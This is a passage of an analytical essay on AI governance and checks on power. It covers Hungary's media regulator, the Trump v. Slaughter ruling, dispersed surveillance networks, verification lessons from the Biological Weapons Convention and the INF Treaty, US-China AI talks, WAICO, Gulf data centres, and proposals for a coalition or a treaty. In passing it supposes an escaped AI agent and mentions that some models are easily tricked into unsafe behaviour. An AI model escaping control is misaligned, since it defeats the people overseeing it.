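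444's *Polyák Gábor bocsánatot kért a Klubrádiótól* (2026) reports that Polyák apologised to Klubrádió on the council's behalf in October and said the council would soon call a new tender. He did not promise that the station would win. András Arató, who chairs the station's board, replied that it should get a frequency, because Hungary would not have carried out the judgment if Klubrádió lost the tender. But a regulator that simply gave a frequency to a station the new government's supporters like would repeat the fault it was trying to correct.

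The facial-recognition law has lasted longer than the old Media Council. Prosecutors dropped the charges against the Pride organisers on 4 June, and the police raised no objection to the 2026 march, but the provisions behind the ban stayed in force, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). In April the EU's Court had already ruled against the 2021 law on which the ban was based. By early September the new government had done nothing to repeal the police's right to identify demonstrators, although Szabó said parliament could repeal the law as quickly as it had passed it.

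The contrast makes political sense because a government has more reason to remove people its opponents appointed than to give up a power it inherited. The old council was an obstacle to the new government, while the camera law was a danger only to its critics.

### Trump v. Slaughter and the independence of US agencies

Congress designed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to be partly independent of the president. It has five members, no more than three of them from one party, and the law allowed a president to dismiss one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. Dozens of other agencies, including those that oversee labour relations and energy markets, have similar rules.

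President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He wrote to them that their continued service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. He did not accuse them of misconduct in the letters. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which were bound by the 1935 precedent, but the Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three on 29 June 2026.

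Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all of "the executive power" to the president. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the majority considered all of this executive work. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, under this reasoning, an official who does such work must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss that official at will.

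The majority also argued that officials whom the president can remove stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", in Roberts's words, quoted in Texas Standard. Voters who dislike how the FTC treats a company know to blame the president, and they can replace him. They have no obvious remedy if the decision is made by an unelected commissioner whom nobody can dismiss. Supporters stress that the principle is neutral between parties, and Smith (2026) writes in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the power belongs to "any president".

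Hungary gives this argument some support. The Media Council's formal independence would have protected Fidesz's appointees even after voters rejected the party. A rule that lets each new government replace the regulator's leaders prevents that.

But the argument depends on the next election being fair, and a regulator under the president's control can affect that. It could delay an unfriendly broadcaster's merger or investigate a company that carries opposition advertising. Voters also cannot vote out a second-term president, because the Constitution bars him from standing again. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, which two other justices joined, relied more on history. She argued that the ruling upset more than a century of practice, going back to the first modern independent agency in 1887.

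On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook stay on the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Congressional Research Service reads this as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had failed to let Cook argue her case before firing her. Sotomayor asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should be exempt. A new AI commission would have no long tradition to support a similar exemption.

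The ruling would change little in the FRONTIER Act, which gives its strongest powers to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can already dismiss. It matters more for any plan to put AI under an independent commission. It also bears on the FTC's inquiry into AI developers, because the commissioners in charge now know that the president can dismiss them for a decision he dislikes.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present before an agency acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. Suppose that a five-seat AI commission needed four votes to suspend a model, and that the law reserved two seats for the other party. The president's three appointees could not act alone, and firing the other two members would leave the commission unable to act. To work against a determined president, the rule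 would have to require four votes even when seats were empty.

Such a rule does more to protect companies from political misuse than to protect the public from companies. A president who wanted to spare a friendly developer could stop the commission from acting by dismissing two members, and the Senate could do the same by refusing to confirm anyone. Letting a court suspend a model in an emergency, at the request of, say, a US state attorney general, would partly address this problem. Congress could also take powers back from existing agencies, but Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that it might need enough votes to override a veto.

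### Surveillance systems with many owners

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) found that whether scattering control is safer than concentrating it depends on how a system is scattered. Hungary and the United States might seem to suggest that scattering is safer in general. The study covered AI systems in six states, which ranged from the Netherlands to China. It traced each system through ten stages, from the original idea to current use, and looked for features that help officials coerce people or escape scrutiny.

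The most centralised systems were in China and Russia. In Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines biometric, medical, location and communications data on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and flags people for detention. The Moscow metro introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system, as a convenient way to pay. By 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 people over protests, and some residents said the police arrested them before public holidays, when no protest had taken place. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the security services and law enforcement.

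Flock Safety, an American company, sells number-plate cameras to police forces, businesses and residents' associations in more than 6,000 cities. The customers own the data, so no single official controls it. Yet Sania and colleagues report that informal sharing has given federal agencies ways around state laws that limit the use of such data. Users have to record why they searched, but their reasons are often too vague to audit. The company, its customers and the police share responsibility, which also makes it hard for anyone to shut the network down.

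Divided authority requires several bodies to agree before the government can act, but an official using a network like Flock's needs only one willing owner. If each of *n* owners would independently share data improperly with probability *b*, the chance that at least one would is 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ. If *b* were 5%, a figure invented for illustration, an official who can ask 50 owners would have a 92% chance of finding one. Scattered ownership restrains the official only if every owner is bound by the same limits and someone checks the searches.

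In two cases, the effect of an independent audit depended on whether those in charge were willing to act on it. Amsterdam let outside experts examine SlimmeCheck, a system for detecting welfare fraud, and published the results of its pilot. The tests showed that the system wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city abandoned it. Outside auditors criticised British police vans that use live facial recognition because operators had wide discretion over when to use them, but the police kept expanding the programme.

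Sania and her co-authors looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left the features that prevent them for later work. They can therefore show that a democracy's system shares some dangerous features with an autocracy's, but not that it is equally dangerous. A published audit, for example, could help a Dutch applicant but not a Uyghur detainee.

### Whether the regulators kept anyone in power

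In China and Hungary, the ruling party controlled the state before it controlled the regulator. The Communist Party had governed for more than 70 years when it issued rules for chatbots, and Fidesz needed its two-thirds majority to create the Media Council. So neither regulator is likely to have caused the entrenchment at the start, though both served the governments that controlled them.

Hungary's Media Council may still have helped Viktor Orbán's government to last, but its effect can't be separated from those of friendly public broadcasters, constitutional changes and Orbán's support among many voters. He won four elections in a row from 2010, then lost heavily in 2026 with the council's members still in place. A captured regulator was therefore not enough to keep him in power, at least once he faced a strong challenger.

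An AI regulator might have more control than a media regulator. When Klubrádió lost its frequency, its listeners could follow it online, where it did not need a frequency from the council. A developer barred from releasing a frontier model would have no similar alternative, because it could not hide its data centres. Chinese developers have no such way to offer a public service at home, and their models refuse some requests as a result. Rules that keep downloadable models available would preserve some way around the regulator, but they would also keep any dangerous models available.

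In Hungary, outside checks worked better than long terms of office or two-thirds vote requirements, because Fidesz could not appoint the judges of the EU's Court of Justice or decide when EU funds would be released. But these checks were slow, and a country outside such a union has no equivalent.

*Comprehensive structural reform of public service broadcasting* (Sorbán, 2026) describes a new Hungarian law under which an 18-member council will write the public broadcasters' charter and review their work each year. The Academy of Sciences, the historic churches, the Olympic Committee and other listed organisations send the council's members, so no party has to vote for them. An AI regulator could draw some of its members from universities, professional bodies and consumer groups in the same way. To control the regulator, a government would then have to capture those organisations or change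 the list, which in Hungary is an annex to an ordinary statute.

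## Whether AI governance can depend on less democratic states

A country that governs AI well at home may still depend on foreign governments that face few checks. Hungary's voters, courts and European Union partners could challenge its media regulator, but they have no such power over a model trained in Beijing or a computing centre in Abu Dhabi. Some kinds of dependence require much more trust than others.

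### Four kinds of dependence

A country may depend on another state's domestic rules. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3, a powerful model that anyone can download and modify. A month later it ranked just behind two Claude models on one performance index, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Nobody can recall a model once people abroad have copies, so Chinese officials may be the last who can stop a dangerous one. China's AI rules mostly cover services for its own public, but Chatham House cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users may download their models.

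Depending on states to comply with a treaty is more demanding. If the United States halts a training run because China has promised to do the same, and China secretly continues, the United States loses ground.

Less democratic states could outvote democracies in international bodies that write standards or recommend policies. They could also offer a poor country help with something else in return for its vote on AI.

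Territory matters because companies want to build computing centres where energy and money are plentiful. The host government controls the power supply and the police, no matter who runs the machines under the contract.

The damage from misplaced trust varies. If Chinese officials allow the release of a dangerous model, other countries are no worse off for having hoped they would stop it, provided those countries kept up their own defences. A country that keeps a treaty while its rival breaks it loses whatever it gave up to comply. Members can ignore a hostile vote in a body that has no power to bind them, but a company can't easily move a computing centre after the host country changes its mind.

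### How far democracies can go alone

The main argument for including less democratic states is that a limit that binds only democracies may let other states overtake them. How soon this would happen depends on how strict the limit is.

Suppose developers in democracies are *L* months ahead, and a law slows them to a fraction *r* of their rivals' pace. Their lead would last *L* / (1 − *r*) months. If the lead were eight months, a figure invented for illustration, a law that delayed them by two months a year would eliminate it in four years. A law that halved their pace would do so in 16 months, and a complete pause in eight. Democracies could therefore require ordinary safety testing with little help from China, at least for a while, but they would need a great deal of help to sustain a long pause.

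The calculation assumes that the rivals keep a steady pace and gain nothing by copying. The size of the real lead is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. Both could be right, since a country with worse chips can still produce a good model.

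If an autocracy overtook the democracies, it would affect liberty as well as trade. In the Forethought estimates, this was one of the two most likely ways for a very small group to gain lasting power.

Hostile states have also cooperated against shared dangers. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox. The Soviets gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, the United States supplied money and experts, and the disease was gone by 1980. Yet Soviet scientists were also preparing smallpox as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, who helped run the weapons programme. A government can sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe and still cheat where it sees an advantage.

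President Xi Jinping told President Trump in November 2026 that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's wording, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Chatham House observes that human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the internet regulator. This makes Xi's statement more believable in one respect, since a party that tolerates no rival has a selfish reason to fear AI it can't control, but that motive gives the Party no reason to limit AI that obeys it.

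### What a government might do with a seat at the table

Critics fear that a less democratic state would sign an agreement limiting AI and then secretly break it. Its journalists cannot investigate and its engineers may go to prison for talking, so other countries lose two of the usual ways of detecting violations.

A less democratic state might use a safety agreement to justify censorship. If a treaty required members to prevent "harmful" AI output, each government would decide what was harmful, and some would include criticism of themselves. Research controls carry a similar risk, because a duty to watch for forbidden experiments gives the police an approved reason to read scientists' messages. Negotiators can reduce both risks by limiting a treaty to specific technical acts, such as training models above a set size, and not regulating what models may say.

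The remaining fear is that China will shape global standards. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, argues in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that China promotes "cyber sovereignty", which in practice means deferring to state control of information. He expects Chinese-led bodies to spread this view gradually, by training officials and setting technical standards, until governments accept it as good practice.

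Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, doubts that documents will matter so much. She thinks the new organisation mostly packages aid and training that China already provides, and that norms might instead spread through the cheap models and infrastructure that countries install. If she is right, democracies could win every vote on standards and still lose influence as countries adopt free Chinese models. She adds that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, so a Chinese-led body that encouraged better safety testing would help everyone.

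### Two promises by the Soviet Union

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but gives nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that made medicines and vaccines as cover for weapons research. The network eventually employed about 30,000 people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists thought this plausible for years. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik,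 who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

Alibek later wrote that he had believed the United States was doing the same thing in secret. The Americans had given up their programme in 1969, but the convention gave the Soviets no way to check. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet cheating and weakened that excuse for it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles and made short-notice visits to declared sites. They also lived beside one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check what left. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

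Mikhail Gorbachev's government kept the treaty that inspectors could check, but it broke the one without inspections by letting Biopreparat go on working. The Soviet Union was more open in 1988 than in 1975, but his reforms alone therefore don't explain the difference.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | INF Treaty | A limit on large AI training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a violator must hide | Germs and production equipment | Missiles and launchers | Chips, power use and what the chips are doing |
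| Innocent uses of the same equipment | Many, including vaccines | Very few | Many, including running existing models |
| Inspection rights | None | Site visits and resident inspectors until 2001 | None agreed |

Inspection is only part of the explanation. A missile is also much harder to disguise than a flask of anthrax, and the Soviet Union had a strong reason to want American missiles out of Europe. Inspectors would have made the biological convention harder to break, but not as reliable as the INF Treaty.

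Democratic states can also obstruct inspection. Negotiators spent six years on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the George W. Bush administration rejected it in 2001. It argued that inspections would fail to catch violators and would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets. AI companies could object to inspections of their computing centres for the same reasons.

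### What inspectors could see in AI

AI chips, like missiles, can be tracked, because a country needs large numbers of them and only a few companies can make the best ones. It is much harder to know what a chip is computing, just as it is hard to tell whether a fermenter is producing a vaccine or a weapon.

Large computing centres are the easiest part of AI development to find. Ansari notes that inspectors can estimate a site's computing activity from its electricity use and use infrared images to detect the heat of undeclared centres. But a country can train a modest model on very little power. BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training, while a one-gigawatt centre draws more than 6,000 times as much. Inspectors also cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by electricity use, and nobody has published the rate of false alarms.

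Inspectors could learn more from cloud companies' billing records, which already show which chips a customer uses and for how long. Software that analyses such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though only when nobody was trying to fool it. Even at that accuracy, inspectors would get many false leads. Suppose a country runs 1,000 large computing jobs, 20 of which are secret AI training, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag 19 secret jobs and 49 innocent ones. Inspectors could follow up all 68, but a less democratic state could cite the false alarms to justify refusing a visit.

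The most useful evidence would come from the chips themselves. Nvidia's H100 already counts the operations it performs, but these counters are meant for debugging, and a chip's owner could tamper with them. A secure meter would need new hardware that nobody has yet demonstrated. Ansari finds that, throughout the field, the tools a treaty most needs are among the least developed.

He suggests aiming for chips that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than chips that nobody can tamper with. A government could still tamper with a chip, but other countries would learn of it in time to respond. This is a sensible standard for a treaty between states that expect each other to look for loopholes. It works only for chips that inspectors know about, so they would also need to track chips from the factory.

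Some violations would leave inspectors little evidence. A state could split a training run among several sites, improve an existing model with relatively little computing, train a small model to imitate a larger one, or copy a finished model onto portable drives. Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed limit on computing, because they let developers do more with the same number of operations. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, then after three years developers could stay within the limit while training a model that would originally have required eight times as much computing.

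The chance to build inspection into hardware depends on a few companies making most of the advanced chips, which may not last. AsiaOne reports that Bessent thinks China is ordering few of the American chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own supply. Export controls give China another reason to do so. They may preserve a lead in the short term but reduce the number of chips a future treaty could track.

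### Washington and Beijing start talking

After their presidents met in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. This is much less than a limit verified by inspections. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical, though the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI".

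In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he wanted neither side to have illusions about their differences.

The incident channel depends on what each government knows about its own companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. American reporting duties come from US states rather than the federal government, so a gap in American law could delay warnings between the two countries as easily as Chinese secrecy could.

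Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions and that AI must not act autonomously in them. This agreement goes further than the November 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But like the Soviet promise to give up biological weapons, which Biopreparat secretly broke, it is hard to verify, because no inspector could tell from outside whether an officer had considered an AI system's recommendation or only pressed a button.

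The limits of the relationship were obvious that week. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that would control and stifle AI. Three days earlier, his administration had tightened the rules on advanced chips in overseas computing centres that Chinese companies can rent. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied. Bessent defended the American lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

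McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that U.S.-China relations allow. The results still have some value, because a warning channel needs little trust. If China warns of an escaped AI agent, American officials can check their own networks for it. If China stays silent, they are no worse off than without the channel, as long as they don't treat the silence as proof that nothing happened.

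### Votes in Shanghai and New York

China is also building its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

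Xi presents WAICO as a way for poorer countries to gain a share of AI and a say in its rules. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the launch and similarly said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". China has promised members training and cooperation centres.

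Waico's membership mixes types of government. Russia, Belarus and Cuba signed, and so did Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which hold competitive elections. No G7 or EU country signed, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join.

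How much a democracy would risk by joining WAICO depends largely on how the organisation votes. In August it was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, unanimity usually protects each member from the rest but slows decisions, while majority voting is quicker but makes states in the minority reluctant to join. Weighted voting tends to attract powerful states at the expense of weaker ones, and members comply less. The review also finds no correlation between how democratic an organisation's founders are and which voting rule they choose, so WAICO's voting rule can't be predicted from its membership alone.

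A bad voting rule would matter little if WAICO only offered training and advice. It would matter more if governments began requiring the AI they buy to meet WAICO's standards, because a company in a democracy might then build those standards into models that everyone uses.

The United Nations has taken a more cautious route. General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) created an independent scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue among governments. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. They summarise research without recommending particular policies. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

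Less democratic states vote on who sits on the panel, but they would find it hard to control what it writes. Its reports are not binding, and other scientists can check them. A captured panel could still do harm by playing down research on surveillance or censorship, so its members need to publish their evidence and any dissent.

### American computing centres in the Gulf

The United States has already chosen to depend on less democratic states for places to build AI data centres. In May 2025, President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. It would include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre that the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The developers expected to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Saudi Arabia's state-backed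 company Humain has made similar plans with American partners.

The Gulf states want an industry that will outlast oil, and they have energy and money to offer. American officials argue that if the region is going to build computing centres, it should use American chips under American supervision rather than Chinese chips. American companies also get computing capacity sooner than they could at home, where they often wait years for a grid connection.

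A host government could cut the power, seize the chips, demand favours for its security services or refuse entry to inspectors. Saudi Arabia has already taken over one American-built industry, buying out the American owners of the oil company Aramco between 1973 and 1980. But an oil field keeps its value for decades, while a chip is outdated within a few years, so a government that seized a computing centre would soon need new chips from the United States.

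That gives the United States more influence over a computing centre than it had over the oil fields, but the advantage is weaker in a short crisis. A ruler who needed enormous computing power for six months would not care much about replacements. A stolen model would also stay useful for a while without further help from its developer. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping their most capable models and largest training runs at home and using the Gulf to serve ordinary customers. The centres are also within range of Iranian missiles, and contracts with the UAE cannot remove that risk.

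The Gulf centres suggest that current policy does not separate democracies from other states. Pax Silica, the American initiative to secure supply chains for AI and chips, includes the UAE and Qatar. The November chip rule requires licences for shipments to Brazil and Indonesia, which are far more democratic, though it exempts companies with American headquarters, according to HeadTopics. The administration says it is worried that Chinese companies will get access to the chips, and whether a country holds elections does little to predict that.

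### A coalition of democracies or a treaty with China

Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition first. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety tests, defend one another against hostile AI and reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Countries less naturally aligned with the democracies could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and the benefits of membership would give them a reason to do so. He thinks the coalition would still be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" any that never joined.

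The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, would instead start with the main rivals, the United States and China. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the two countries, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of smaller but still substantial runs. Its members would track AI chips, gather them where inspectors could visit, and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify. MIRI concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

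The limit is very strict, at a tenth of the threshold at which Anthropic's proposed testing rules would begin and a hundredth of the one in Illinois law. MIRI is trying to stop progress towards superintelligence, whereas Amodei is trying to ensure that democracies reach it first and more safely.

MIRI's proposed treaty and Amodei's proposed coalition depend on less democratic states in different ways. The treaty needs China to comply, but the other parties don't have to trust China if the inspections work. Those inspections would need tools for monitoring inside chips that don't exist yet. Amodei's coalition can start without China, but it works only as long as its members stay ahead. It also has to persuade excluded states that joining is better than catching up. Chinese officials might well read "contain and outcompete" as a reason to speed up, which would make a later treaty harder to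 reach.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to support chip controls on China, because it competes with Chinese developers. It has accepted investment from a less democratic government as well, through Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in 2025. MIRI does not sell AI, but its treaty would require every member government to monitor chips and researchers within its borders. That monitoring would be useful to a government inclined to entrench its power, whether in China or the United States.

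The proposals could be combined. A coalition with a secure lead could offer China a verified limit, with access to chips as an incentive. It would have to make the offer while it was still ahead and persuade China that it wouldn't use the lead for something else. The coalition's members would also have to accept inspectors, which its founders may be less willing to do.

The United States and China would lead MIRI's proposed treaty, but neither has a strong public mandate. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. The share who trusted their own government ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India.

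Pew did not survey people in China. Most people have seen little of how any of these powers regulate AI, so the answers probably reflect the powers' general reputations. Those reputations still matter when a coalition is seeking members, and one led by the United States alone might attract fewer countries than one in which Europe had an equal part.

### When a member's government changes

Relying on a coalition of democracies means assuming that its members will stay democratic. V-Dem's downgrading of the United States and Hungary's years under Orbán cast doubt on that assumption, and several such changes will probably occur during a treaty meant to last for decades.

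If each of a coalition's 20 members had an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of ceasing to be a democracy in any year, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years would be 87%. A coalition therefore needs a plan from the start for members that stop being democracies.

The INF Treaty survived a far greater change when the Soviet Union dissolved four years after signing it. Russia took over most of the Soviet obligations, and American inspectors kept working as the country became more democratic. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia, by then much less democratic, of having tested a banned missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Time-limited inspection rights may expire just when a less trustworthy government is in power.

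International organisations that admit states for their values have had trouble removing members that abandon those values. Russia joined the Council of Europe in 1996 and became steadily less democratic, but the organisation expelled it only in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russians then lost the ability to take later abuses to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2018 the European Union began proceedings that could have led to Hungary losing its vote, but the crucial step needed the agreement of every other member, and Hungary could count on an ally to block it.

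Amodei would require coalition members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards. This is more useful here than a test of whether a country is a democracy, because outsiders can check whether a government has bought facial recognition for use at protests, or whether courts can review its surveillance, years before they would agree that it had stopped being democratic. But his essay does not explain who would judge a member or how the others could suspend it, and a coalition whose members keep full authority over their own affairs might have no way to do either.

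A suspension rule that excludes the accused member from the vote and needs less than unanimity would work faster than the EU's. But the strongest member could abuse it by threatening a smaller one with suspension to win a trade dispute. Published criteria and a panel of judges from several countries would make such abuse harder, much as they would for a national regulator.

The coalition would also have shared a great deal by then, and it could not easily recover the chips and equipment it had sent to a member whose government had just cancelled an election. It could stop sending replacements and updates, which would hurt within a few years, but the government might entrench its power before then.
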